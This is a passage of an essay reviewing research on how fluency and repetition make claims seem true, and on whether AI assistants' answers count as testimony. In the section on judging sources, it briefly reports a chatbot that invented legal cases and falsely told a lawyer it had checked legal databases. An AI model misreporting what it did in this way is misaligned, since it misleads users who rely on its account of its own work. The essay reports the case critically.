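Johnson and Eagly also noticed that the results depended on who ran the study. Weak arguments matter more here because they resemble claims that a hearer ought to reject. In studies by Petty, Cacioppo and researchers linked to them, personal stakes made weak arguments less persuasive by 0.58 standard deviations. In other researchers' studies, the average difference was 0.01. Strong arguments showed a similar pattern, with differences of 0.56 and 0.14. Johnson and Eagly could not explain why the two groups' results differed. Independent judges did not rate the first group's strong and weak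 arguments as further apart than other researchers' were. The first group may have made the stakes more vivid or left weaker results unpublished. The evidence was also narrow, since 11 of the 20 studies of personal outcomes used the same proposal for a comprehensive exam.

Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports more favourable evidence from a larger synthesis, Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects, which confirmed that the quality of arguments matters more when people think carefully. This eases the worry about a single group of researchers. But careful thinking also depends on things like distraction and how much a person enjoys thinking, so the result supports the claim about stakes only indirectly.

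The 1981 finding that people with little at stake rely on the source may hold only under certain conditions. In a meta-analysis by Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, low motivation or ability made a source's credibility more influential only when people had no prior attitude and could not form one from the message. Most people who ask when a bridge opened meet both of these conditions.

Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?* (Kerr, Schultz and colleagues, 2015) repeated a 1983 study by Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in which some participants expected to choose a disposable razor after seeing an advertisement for one. The repeat study, with 673 participants in three countries, reproduced 3 of 27 findings. However, only 50 to 75 per cent of the high-involvement participants remembered that they would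 be choosing a razor, compared with 93 per cent in the original. In the United States and Australia, participants also found the strong arguments no more persuasive than the weak ones. These failures are weak evidence about whether stakes made people think more, because extra thought can't help readers separate good arguments from bad if they see no difference between them.

Replications of a related finding, that people who enjoy demanding thought respond more to the quality of arguments, suggest that the early estimates were too large. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* lists a replication with 2,365 participants, who preferred strong arguments overall but showed no reliable difference between those who enjoy demanding thought and those who don't. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) then used a revised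 procedure with 1,219 people in nine locations and found the difference, though it was much smaller than in the original study. Both replications concern a personality trait rather than personal stakes, but they are a reason to be wary of the large numbers in the 1981 table.

Kruglanski and Thompson, whose objection Simply Psychology also describes, argue that there may be one kind of thinking, not two. In the classic experiments, the arguments were usually longer and harder to process than the information about the source, so people with little at stake may have used whatever was easiest. Even so, the point about stakes would hold, because people with less to lose would still be putting in less effort.

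### Having to justify an answer

Sometimes a person risks losing other people's good opinion. Psychologists call the expectation of having to explain one's judgments to others accountability. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it reduces some biases and makes others worse. Self-critical thinking is most likely when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know.

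Psych Safety's *Accountability* describes a 1983 study by Tetlock in which people expected to explain their views to someone else. Those who knew that the other person was liberal or conservative moved their stated positions toward that person's and thought no more deeply than before. Those who didn't know the other person's views kept their positions but thought in more complex ways, apparently because they were trying to anticipate objections. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock compares some of the shifts toward a known audience to an elastic band, because people snap back to their earlier position once the audience has gone.

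Timing matters because people defend what they have already said or done. Tetlock explains that when people can no longer undo a decision, they spend most of their effort finding reasons why they are right and their critics are wrong, which makes them more extreme and rigid. A reporter who asks an assistant about the bridge before writing an article may look for reasons to doubt 1931, but may work just as hard to find support for it when answering a reader's complaint after publication.

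The inequality assumes that the only way to avoid the loss is to catch the error. Accountable people can often avoid it by giving an answer that their audience will accept. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, gives the example of an advertising agency, where research staff are likely to favour the quantitative style of their supervisors, and creative staff empathy and personal judgment. Having to justify a decision can push each group further toward its own style. The managers may be thinking hard, but partly about what their colleagues will approve of.

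### More time and the same mistakes

Paying for right answers is a cleaner test, because the bonus doesn't depend on anyone's approval. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave reasoning problems to 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student solved one kind of problem for a flat payment, then another kind for a bonus. The researchers randomly assigned sessions to a standard bonus of about $1.30 or a large one of about $130, more than the median student's monthly income.

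The problems were familiar ones from research on bias. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 shillings for the ball, but the answer is 5. Another concerns a test for breast cancer. One per cent of the women screened have the disease, and the test is positive for 80 per cent of those who have it and 9.6 per cent of those who don't. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is

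$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.096} \approx 0.078,$$

or about 8 per cent, and most people guess far higher. Students saw some medical and accident problems in percentages and others in counts of people, which are easier to follow. A card task asked which cards they had to turn over to test a rule, either about colours and numbers or about the drinking age in a bar.

The large bonus increased the time students spent by about 40 per cent on average. The next table shows how much this helped.

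| Task | Extra time per question | Correct with standard bonus | Change with large bonus (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and a similar puzzle | 56 seconds | 38% | +9.9 |
| Probabilities, in percentages | 142 seconds | 11% | −2.7 |
| Probabilities, in counts | 191 seconds | 25% | +7.5 |
| Cards, colours and numbers | 52 seconds | 19% | −4.8 |
| Cards, drinking age | 29 seconds | 59% | +2.8 |

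Only the first change was statistically significant. In a further task, students estimated quantities after comparing them with an arbitrary number, which pulled their estimates toward it. The large bonus did not reduce this pull. Some of these null results are firmer than others. Enke and colleagues could rule out an improvement of more than 3 points on the abstract card task, but they could not rule out one as large as 18 on the probability problems stated as counts.

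Economists and Harvard students who forecast the results expected performance to be about a quarter higher with the large bonus than with the standard one. They seem to have assumed that most errors come from not trying. Enke and colleagues argue instead that many of these problems require looking at them the right way, which effort alone doesn't ensure. Among students with the same bonus, those who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right.

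The puzzle where the bonus helped supports this reading. Somebody tempted to answer 10 shillings can test it without special knowledge by adding up the prices. The bat would cost 110 and the pair 120, so 10 must be wrong. Someone who doesn't already know how to combine the figures in the cancer problem has no such test, and can reread the 80 per cent many times without finding anything wrong with it.

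The results also suggest that people may not adjust their effort finely to what they stand to lose. Students took about as long with the standard bonus as with no bonus, and spent the extra 40 per cent only when the bonus was a hundred times larger. The comparison with no bonus is weaker evidence, since the unpaid questions always came first. Still, it suggests that small differences in stakes, such as those between one idle question and another, may have little effect on scrutiny.

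The experiment is limited in two ways as evidence about people who read answers. The students had to solve the problems themselves, so they weren't shown a fluent false claim, as people are in studies that pay them to judge statements or to use AI advice well. They also had to rely on their own thinking. If they could have consulted a textbook or a statistician, the large bonus might have led them to do so, and many more might have found the right answer. The experiment shows how little people can gain by thinking harder, but not how high stakes would affect verification.

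Large stakes fairly reliably make people try harder, but effort reduces error only if they have some way to detect the error. In the model, $L$ affects whether a user checks, and $d$ is the chance that a check catches an error. A user who checks every answer will still accept a false one in a share $p(1-d)$ of cases. With the search described at the start and a true error rate of 5 per cent, that share is 1 per cent. If $d$ is zero, it stays at 5 per cent however much the user has at stake.

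## How fluency makes claims seem true

Readers are most likely to look for an error when something about a claim bothers them, and smooth text gives them less to be bothered by. Psychologists explain this by the feeling that comes with reading a statement easily, perhaps because the print is clear or the reader has met the idea before. The feeling is often just a faint sense of familiarity, and readers take it as a sign that the statement is true.

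The last step can go wrong because the feeling doesn't indicate its cause. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people are more sensitive to their feelings than to what produced them. An argument can be easier to follow because it is coherent, which is a reason to believe it, or because it is printed in dark type on a white page, which is not. Both kinds of ease can feel much the same to the reader.

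People make a similar mistake about what they have seen before. *The Moses illusion* describes an experiment by Whittlesea and colleagues (1990) in which participants were more likely to think they had already seen a new word when the display made it easy to read, apparently because they mistook visual clarity for memory.

Ease of reading influences people's judgments more when it is unexpected. Reber and Unkelbach describe a study in which people read real words, pronounceable nonsense such as HENSION and awkward nonsense such as STOFWUS, then tried to recognise which items they had seen earlier. They read the real words most easily, but they most often falsely recognised the pronounceable nonsense. People expect ordinary words to be easy to read, but when a made-up word was surprisingly easy, they apparently assumed they had seen it before.

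### Legibility and repetition

In a review, Schwarz (2020) distinguishes perceptual fluency, the ease of making out a stimulus, from conceptual fluency, the ease of grasping what it means. Print colour affects perceptual fluency, while a helpful context affects conceptual fluency. Repeating a sentence word for word improves both.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested perceptual fluency by itself. They showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some statements were in red or blue, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students called the harder-to-read statements true about half the time, as they would by guessing, and the easier ones true significantly more often. The effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations.

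Repetition has a larger effect. Hasher and colleagues (1977) asked people to rate the truth of plausible statements in sessions two weeks apart, and repeated some of the statements in later sessions. One of the false statements was that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947. People rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true than the new ones, a result now called the illusory truth effect.

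The effect may occur because people remember hearing the statement and treat that memory as support. But Reber and Unkelbach point out that it also occurs when people don't recognise the statement. In a study by Begg and colleagues (1992), participants learned that everything one voice said was false. They later rated those statements as truer than statements they had never heard. They had apparently forgotten which voice went with which statement, but the statements still felt easy to process.

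Dechêne and colleagues (2010) combined 51 studies and found that people rated repeated statements about half a standard deviation truer than new ones. The estimate fell to 0.39 when they compared ratings of the same statement before and after repetition. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, covered 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing from the literature. After correcting for this, they estimated the difference between repeated and new statements at 0.37.

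The basic effect also holds up when researchers commit to their methods in advance. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested people immediately, a day, a week and a month after they first saw the statements. The effect appeared at all four intervals, with average truth ratings of 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones.

Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, directly compared how repetition and legibility affect truth ratings. They repeated statements in different words, so that only the meaning was familiar. Someone who had read "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" might later see "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys". On a six-point scale, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.43 points in one experiment and 0.82 in another. Strong colour contrast, which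 made the statements easier to read, raised them by 0.10 and 0.24.

When participants rated how attractive the statements looked, the pattern reversed. Contrast raised those ratings by at least a point, and repetition had little or no effect. People therefore seem to rely more on the kind of ease that is relevant to the question, which for truth is ease of understanding. If so, how a claim is expressed could matter more than how clearly it appears on the screen.

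### Wording, rhyme and coherence

There is less evidence about wording itself. Hansen and Wänke reported in *Truth From Language and Truth From Fit* (2010) that people judged trivia statements truer when the wording was concrete rather than abstract. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons tried to repeat the result with much greater statistical power in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (2019). In their first experiment, the standardised difference was 0.08, with a margin of error that included zero, and their results as a whole did not match the original pattern.

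Rhyme may help a saying seem true. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that people judged sayings more accurate when they rhymed than when a substitute word removed the rhyme. Reber and Unkelbach illustrate the change with "Birds of a feather flock together" and "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". But a substitute that removes the rhyme often makes the sentence clumsier too, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from rhyme.

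Coherence also makes text easier to process. Topolinski and colleagues found that people processed sets of three words more easily when the words were related, as salt, deep and foam are through the sea, even when people didn't notice the connection. But a set of three words isn't a claim, so the finding doesn't show whether this ease makes people believe what they read.

Even if easy reading makes people less careful, making an assistant's answers harder to read would probably annoy users without making them think more carefully. Alter and colleagues (2007) reported that students solved more trick problems, including the bat-and-ball problem, when the type was hard to read. But Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on how many problems people solved.

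### Claims that readers know to be false

Knowing about a subject doesn't reliably protect people from the illusory truth effect, although researchers long thought it did. Reading that the leopard is the fastest land animal can make the claim more believable even to someone who knows that the cheetah is. Fazio and colleagues (2015) repeated statements on both familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Repetition made both kinds more believable by about the same amount, whether the researchers estimated participants' knowledge from general norms or tested it at the end.

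People who rate a claim as more true don't necessarily believe it, since they may only have moved from "certainly false" to "probably false". Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, include highly implausible statements among those that repetition makes more believable. Ye and colleagues note that repetition has not reliably had this effect on extremely implausible statements.

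These results can be reconciled with those of Richter and colleagues, whose readers quickly rejected statements they knew to be false, because people can know something without thinking of it at the right moment. In *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) asked some participants to rate each statement's truth the first time they saw it. This eliminated the later effect of repetition for falsehoods that participants knew enough to recognise, but made no difference for unfamiliar ones. Asking whether a statement is true seems to help by bringing relevant knowledge to mind, so it can't help people who lack that knowledge.

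### Paying people to judge correctly

Participants in these studies usually lose nothing by being wrong. They may rely on how easy a claim is to process because they don't care about the answers, in which case the effect would disappear once mistakes became expensive. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021) tested this with 321 people recruited on a university campus.

Participants first saw 60 trivia statements for 1.5 seconds each, knowing that half were false. They then judged 120 statements, 60 old and 60 new. Everyone received four euros for taking part. One group could also earn up to 12 euros, gaining 10 cents for each correct answer and losing 10 for each mistake. A second group could earn up to 6 euros at half those rates, and a third group had no bonus.

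Across the three groups, participants called 63 per cent of the repeated statements true and 51 per cent of the new ones. The bonuses made people slower but no more accurate.

| Largest possible bonus | Average time per statement | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 seconds | 52.5% |
| 6 euros | 4.3 seconds | 51.3% |
| 12 euros | 4.2 seconds | 52.1% |

Bonuses did not reliably shrink the gap between repeated and new statements either. In an unplanned comparison, the gap was 12.1 percentage points in the two bonus groups combined and 13.4 in the group without a bonus. This difference was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after the researchers excluded two people who had answered "false" to every question. The data were about six times more likely if bonuses had no effect on the gap than if they had one.

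Brashier and Rand's *Illusory Truth Occurs Even with Incentives for Accuracy* (2021) reports two online experiments with 1,188 people. According to Nieman Lab, participants rated 16 statements for interest, then judged those 16 and 16 new ones as true or false. Half knew that the researchers would pick one answer at random and pay a dollar if it was correct. In the second experiment, a reminder of the dollar appeared with every statement. Repetition misled people whether or not they could earn the dollar, and people who did well on trick questions were no better at using the incentive to resist the effect of repetition.

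Both experiments offered weaker incentives than they seem to. Each answer in Brashier and Rand's study was worth only a few cents on average. Speckmann and Unkelbach offered more, but relying on repetition cost their participants very little. Half of the repeated statements were true, so a person who leaned towards "true" got more of those right and more of the false ones wrong. Repetition raised acceptance of false statements by 13.6 points and of true ones by 11.5. On these averages, someone in the 12-euro group would have lost about 13 cents over the experiment. A harder test would make most of the repeated statements false, so that people who believed them lost more money.

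The participants also had little knowledge to draw on. They were right only slightly more often than chance, and the experimenters had told them to turn off their phones so that they couldn't look anything up. The extra half-second they spent per statement shows that the money made them try harder, but trying harder doesn't help much with a fact one has never learned. Enke and colleagues' students had the same problem with the cancer question.

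Other attempts to make people more careful have produced small effects or none. Garcia-Marques and colleagues (2016) asked some participants for accurate answers and others for intuitive ones, and gave some of them letters to memorise while they judged the statements. Repetition added 1.1 points on a seven-point scale for people who were trying to be accurate and had nothing to memorise, compared with 1.4 for people who were answering intuitively while memorising letters. *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, a thesis, reports that a prompt designed to motivate people had no effect, even when they knew the relevant facts. Hurrying people doesn't seem to increase the effect of repetition either. In one experiment, students who had to answer within 650 milliseconds called 62 per cent of repeated statements true, compared with 61 per cent for students with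 no time limit.

Schwarz expected fluency to influence people less when they had more to lose, but the experiments give little support for this in cases where people can only think harder about an unfamiliar claim. High stakes could still protect users by leading them to look the claim up, which none of these participants could do.

### Warnings and early judgments

Jalbert and colleagues (2020) found that telling people half the statements were false reduced the illusory truth effect when the warning came before they first read the statements, but not when it came just before the final judgments. By then, people may no longer be able to tell how much of a statement's familiarity comes from having read it earlier.

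Across the wider literature, however, early warnings seem less effective. Ye and colleagues estimated the effect of repetition at 0.34 with a warning before the first reading and 0.44 without one, but the difference was not reliable once they accounted for other features of the studies. Speckmann and Unkelbach's participants knew from the beginning that half the statements were false, and repetition still influenced them.

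Getting people to judge each statement when they first read it works better. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, the effect was 0.10 in studies that did this, compared with 0.47 when participants just read or listened. The benefit seems to fade after about two days. Many of these studies used statements that participants might know something about, and Brashier and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit depends on such knowledge.

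Phrasing claims as questions can weaken the effect of repetition on belief, even when the subject is unfamiliar. In *"Questioning" the truth effect*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) showed people either statements, such as "The largest lithium deposits in the world are located in Bolivia", or the same content as questions. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.87 standard deviations for statements and 0.24 for questions. The experiment had only 100 participants, and the increase for questions was not statistically reliable. In two larger experiments, questions again reduced the effect substantially but did not remove it. A question doesn't assert anything, so readers may be less inclined to store its content as a fact.

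People best resist the effect of repetition when they learn at the outset that a particular claim is false or doubtful. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, such cues reversed the effect on average, and people rated repeated statements as slightly less true than new ones. Phrases such as "it is unlikely that" also reversed it, though this finding is based on only seven results. Labels marking a claim as false had no reliable effect, but there was even less evidence on these.

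### When ease is a good guide to truth

It would be odd if people relied so persistently on a cue that was usually wrong. Fazio and colleagues call judging truth by ease "an accurate and cognitively inexpensive strategy" in many situations, and Reber and Unkelbach set out the conditions under which it works. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that an easy statement is true:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{easy})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{easy})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{easy}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{easy}\mid\text{false})}$$

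The first fraction on the right compares how many true and false statements a person comes across. The last fraction compares how often true and false statements are easy to process.

Reber and Unkelbach begin with statements that are easy to process because the person has encountered them before. They assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy, so the last fraction equals one. An easy statement is then more likely true than false as long as the person encounters more true statements than false ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 repeated statements are true and a person calls 60 per cent of them true, without regard to which ones are. The person will correctly judge 54 of the true statements and 4 of the false ones, or 58 in all, which is better than chance.

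This is a rather weak defence of fluency. Someone who ignored ease and called a random 60 per cent of the statements true would also get 58 right, and someone who believed every statement would get 90. Ease helps people tell true statements from false ones only if the last fraction is greater than one.

Reber and Unkelbach offer two reasons to think that ease of processing is often a sign of truth. The Great Pyramid has one correct height and many possible wrong ones, so people should hear the correct figure more often than any particular mistake. True statements also have to be consistent with one another, and coherent material is easier to process. Both reasons are plausible, but Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that nobody had measured how closely ease and truth go together in everyday life. Both also have exceptions, since a myth can be widely repeated and a lie can be coherent.

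People can also learn to distrust claims that are easy to process. Unkelbach (2007) trained participants on statements they already knew to be true or false, such as "a day has 24 hours." For some of them, all the easy-to-read statements were false. When these participants later judged unfamiliar statements, they believed the hard-to-read ones more. In a study by Corneille and colleagues (2020), people who were thinking about fake news took repetition as a sign that a claim was fake.

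An assistant can write easily read prose on almost any subject, whether or not it has the facts right. Suppose a user thinks 80 per cent of claims are true and has found that true claims are twice as likely to be easy to read as false ones. Ease of reading then doubles the odds that a claim is true from 4:1 to 8:1, or about 89 per cent. If an assistant is also right 80 per cent of the time, but its true and false answers are equally easy to read, the user should stay at 80. A user who still treats ease of reading as a sign of truth will put the chance of error at 11 per cent when it is really 20. Checking will then seem worthwhile only when nearly twice as much is at stake.

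The user's habit of trusting fluent claims isn't foolish, since it may have served them well with other sources. To learn that it doesn't work with an AI assistant, they would need feedback on which statements are false, which Unkelbach gave his participants. A user who never checks the assistant's answers doesn't get that feedback.

### From single statements to paragraphs

Almost none of this research used anything like an assistant's answer. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* notes that most studies use trivia statements. Of the 366 results that Ye and colleagues analysed, 309 came from standalone statements, 43 from headlines and 12 from opinions or marketing claims. The experiments mostly varied whether people had seen a sentence before or how legible it was. Applying the findings to well-written paragraphs is therefore an inference, and the failed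 replication on concrete wording is a reason to be cautious about it.

The effect could be stronger for paragraphs. A good paragraph connects and explains its claims, which makes them easier to understand, and Vogel and colleagues' results suggest that people rely more on ease of understanding than on legibility when they judge truth. Readers may also take polished writing as a sign of a competent writer, which would separately add to the effect. But a paragraph also contains more details that might conflict with what the reader knows. Repetition had a smaller effect, 0.17, for headlines, which are closer than trivia to what people read every day.

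An assistant's consistency could also weaken the effect. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* cites Dechêne and colleagues' finding that the effect occurs reliably only when people see easy and difficult statements together. Wänke and Hansen (2015) reviewed this kind of relative fluency. People who read only fluent answers may stop noticing the fluency, while those who turn to an assistant after reading a badly written forum thread may notice it a great deal. Evidence on this is limited, because only five of the results in Ye and colleagues' analysis came from studies in which each person saw only repeated or only new statements. The average of those five was 0.17, with a margin of error from −0.28 to 0.61.

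A direct test would give people the same true and false claims in either well-written or clumsy paragraphs, with the same length, named source and reasons. If people accepted more false claims from the well-written paragraphs, that would support the argument's second step much better than findings about print colour do. Varying what people could lose, and letting some of them look things up, would show whether stakes protect readers by making them think or by making them check the claims.

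The research on repetition applies to assistants more directly, because a claim doesn't have to be repeated in the same words to seem more believable. An assistant may tell someone that a bridge opened in 1931, and a month later that person may read the same date in an article by a reporter who asked the same assistant. The date is likely to seem a little more believable the second time, although the article adds no independent evidence.

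## Whether a machine's answer is testimony, and what its fluency shows

Readers of that article can rely on the reporter's word for the date, but the reporter had only the assistant's answer. Philosophers who think people may believe what they are told unless they have some reason to doubt it had human speakers in mind. If a language model's answers aren't testimony, this permission may not cover them, in which case the reporter would have needed some other reason to believe the date was 1931.

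Fricker (2023), in *Real and Fake Testimony*, calls such answers fake testimony because they achieve what their human creators want by imitating an intentional act of communication. A phone's spoken directions are another example. For Fricker, whether being fake affects how such answers can spread information is a separate question. People might learn as much from fake testimony as from real testimony.

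### Speaking and answering for it

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, deny that machines can testify. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that a speaker who asserts something commits to defending the claim with reasons and acting as if it were true. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't grab a favourite toy and run. The child doesn't understand what the words commit a speaker to, and so can't really mean them.

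Sparrow and Flenady add that nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does, since it makes no sense to punish it or expect remorse from it. A machine therefore can't take on the commitment needed to assert anything, and its output gives people a reason to believe something only if a human vouches for it. They think this has gone largely unnoticed because somebody has usually vouched for a machine long before the public relies on it.

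Another of Brandom's examples shows a limit of the argument. A parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red isn't describing anything, but a person who knows how reliable it is can infer that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady accept that people can learn from a machine in the same way, by watching its outputs over time and concluding that they track some fact. The person who draws that conclusion is then responsible for it. If a reader disputes the bridge's date, the reporter can't settle the matter by replying that the assistant said so.

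One view treats an assistant as an instrument, like a thermometer. The philosopher Ernest Sosa argues that people may trust their senses without proof but need some rational basis for trusting an instrument, which they can get by using it repeatedly. Marchal and colleagues similarly argue that a system's outputs can be justified if they reliably track the truth, whether or not the system understands them. On this view, a new user has no right to believe an assistant by default, but an experienced user may have good grounds for believing it.

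The comparison with instruments has limits. A thermometer measures one quantity, so its accuracy last week is evidence of its accuracy today. An assistant answers questions about bridges, tax and poetry, and its record on one subject may be weak evidence of its reliability on another. Freiman (2024) argues in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that devices that speak in ordinary language challenge theories of knowledge built around human speakers. Freiman has elsewhere proposed a separate category, technology-based belief, for what people learn from such devices.

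Perhaps an assistant's answers are its developer's testimony. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) traces this idea to Philip Nickel, who imagines a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She asks for the flour, but her father is responsible for the request. If assistants speak for their developers in the same way, a user may believe an answer on whatever terms they would believe the developer.

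But nobody at the company has ever had a view about the bridge. Williams and Bayne think the spokesperson idea works best in cases like Green and Michel's example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and endorses its output in advance. A developer that warns users about mistakes has not given that endorsement. Williams and Bayne also repeat an objection from Butlin and Viebahn. A spokesperson who reads out a script only relays somebody else's assertion, but one who chooses the words is making claims about what that person believes. This takes the same mental capacities that the spokesperson idea was supposed to make unnecessary. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also concludes that treating chatbots as proxies doesn't settle who is responsible for their words.

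Williams and Bayne think chatbots make a limited form of assertion, which they call proto-assertion. A toddler does this when a parent asks about the day and the child answers "zoo!" with only a shaky grasp of the words and of what the parent knows. They point out that chatbots inform people, write differently when asked for fiction, and defend or withdraw claims when challenged. Chatbots' understanding is partial, but Williams and Bayne think understanding, belief and intention all come in degrees.

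Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that to assert something, a system must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and other people must be able to sanction it for getting things wrong. They think models that developers have trained for correctness may meet the first condition but not the second, because losing credibility isn't bad for a model. They imagine a thermometer with a complaint button that recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to criticism but still doesn't assert that the temperature is 12 degrees.

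The toddler comparison suggests that partial assertion gives people only partial permission to believe. A parent accepts "zoo!" because the family had planned a trip, or because the child is usually right about where they have been. The same parent would be more careful with the child's account of what the lions eat. These views therefore differ less in practice than their labels suggest. All of them let people rely on a record of accuracy, and only the view that the developer is speaking might let a complete newcomer accept an answer on somebody's word. They disagree about what the reporter did by printing the date and who is to blame if it is wrong.

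### The usual ways of judging a source

It is hard to find out whether an assistant has earned trust. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, asks whether people can rely on a chatbot even as much as on a shop's website. When the website lists an item as out of stock, Magnus believes it and acts accordingly, knowing that it could be wrong. A single accuracy figure can't settle this, because accuracy varies with the model, the topic and the wording of the prompt, and the developer may change the model between conversations. Magnus therefore goes through five ways in which people judge unfamiliar sources.

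Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it models only how people write, not the world they write about. Its sentences are therefore "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning that it produces them without concern for whether they are true. In 2023, two lawyers in the United States were fined after citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked whether the cases were real, and ChatGPT replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not do.

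This seems to be the weakest part of Magnus's case. Magnus discusses a model that learned Othello purely from written records of moves and developed an internal representation of the board, but argues that a chatbot's representation of a game would be buried among everything else it has learned, so other material could mislead the chatbot. That is a reason to expect mistakes, but how many it makes has to be tested. A source with an imperfect grasp of the world can still be right often enough to deserve trust on some subjects.

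People also consider whether a claim is plausible, which still works for rejecting wild answers. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a little-known idea in the philosophy of science, it named the originators as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who knows no philosophy can see that Rudner and Douglas are missing. Accepting an answer because it is plausible is riskier. Magnus thinks a plausible claim from a sincere person may be enough, especially when little is at stake, but a person usually indicates when they are guessing. Magnus thinks a chatbot makes no distinction between a guess and a report.

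A third method is to ask a source about things one already knows and, if it answers correctly, to trust it on the rest. Magnus calls this calibration, but it is unrelated to the match between confidence and accuracy. It works with people because it would be a coincidence if they knew only what the questioner already knew. ChatGPT often explained a well-known argument related to the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis well and then got the thesis itself badly wrong. When Magnus asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, it answered that it had no information. The test questions had made its later answers worse.

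Magnus used ChatGPT 3.5, mostly in 2023, so the example doesn't show how often current assistants make this mistake. The general difficulty remains, though, because testing an assistant on famous bridges doesn't show how reliable it is on other questions.

Comparing several sources helps only if they don't share their mistakes. Suppose two assistants each get 90 per cent of dates right, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong date one time in ten. Out of 1,000 questions, they will agree on 810 right dates and one wrong one, so a date they agree on is almost certainly right. If both learned their wrong dates from the same web pages, they will agree on 900 right dates and 100 wrong ones, so asking the second assistant adds nothing. Magnus asks why anyone who will also consult traditional sources should bother with the chatbot. One reason is that confirming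 a date in an archive can be quicker than searching for it from scratch.

The remaining method is to judge a source by its style. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people generally pick up the language of a subject while learning the subject. There have always been exceptions, such as people who talk fluently about wine but can't tell one from another. A language model learns to write like a physicist from text, and Magnus concludes that its style is no sign it can be trusted.

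### Signals that cost nothing

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, extends this point from style to almost everything people find reassuring about an assistant. A person needs knowledge and effort to explain a technical subject clearly and without hesitation, so a clear explanation is some evidence of competence. A language model easily produces equally clear text on any subject. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals" because the model really is fluent, but its fluency isn't the evidence of competence that a person's would be.

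The same applies to helpfulness and warmth. When a person spends an hour on somebody else's problem, the time they give up suggests that they care, but an assistant gives up nothing by helping. A good doctor also shows competence by telling a patient when a question is outside their specialty. Maynard thinks language models have no built-in equivalent and sound just as confident on subjects where their training data was thin.

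People already know how to discount signals that take little effort to produce, such as a shop's claim that its coffee is the best in town. Maynard gives several reasons why they may not discount an assistant's prose. It seems to have taken effort, because a person would have needed effort to write it. The assistant has nothing obvious to sell. And its answer addresses the user's particular question, whereas an advertisement is the same for everyone.

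This is a theory, not an experimental result, and Maynard describes it as a way to generate hypotheses. It predicts that hedges and hesitations in an assistant's text would reduce the credibility it gains from fluency, and that effects would be stronger for casual questions than for decisions people know to be important. More speculatively, Maynard suggests that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable because they use assistants more and trust themselves to notice errors. Experience could equally make them better judges.

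Maynard's best evidence about influence is a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 language models, in which AI-written messages changed people's attitudes more than human-written ones. But the study didn't isolate fluency, and Maynard accepts that it doesn't test the theory directly. People may also adapt, just as they learned to be sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century.

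The argument that fluent text is uninformative because it takes little effort to produce has a gap. Effort keeps a signal reliable when the sender has a motive to fake it, as with the peacock's tail, but a signal that takes no effort can also be reliable. Drivers rightly trust a fuel gauge because the level of fuel determines where the needle points. An assistant's wording could be informative in the same way if developers made its confidence depend on how likely it was to be right, because what matters is whether the wording changes when the answer is wrong.

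### Whether the wording changes when the answer is wrong

Grammar and polish probably don't change much. Maynard infers this from how language models generate text. Hedges and statements of confidence are different, and the evidence on them is indirect.

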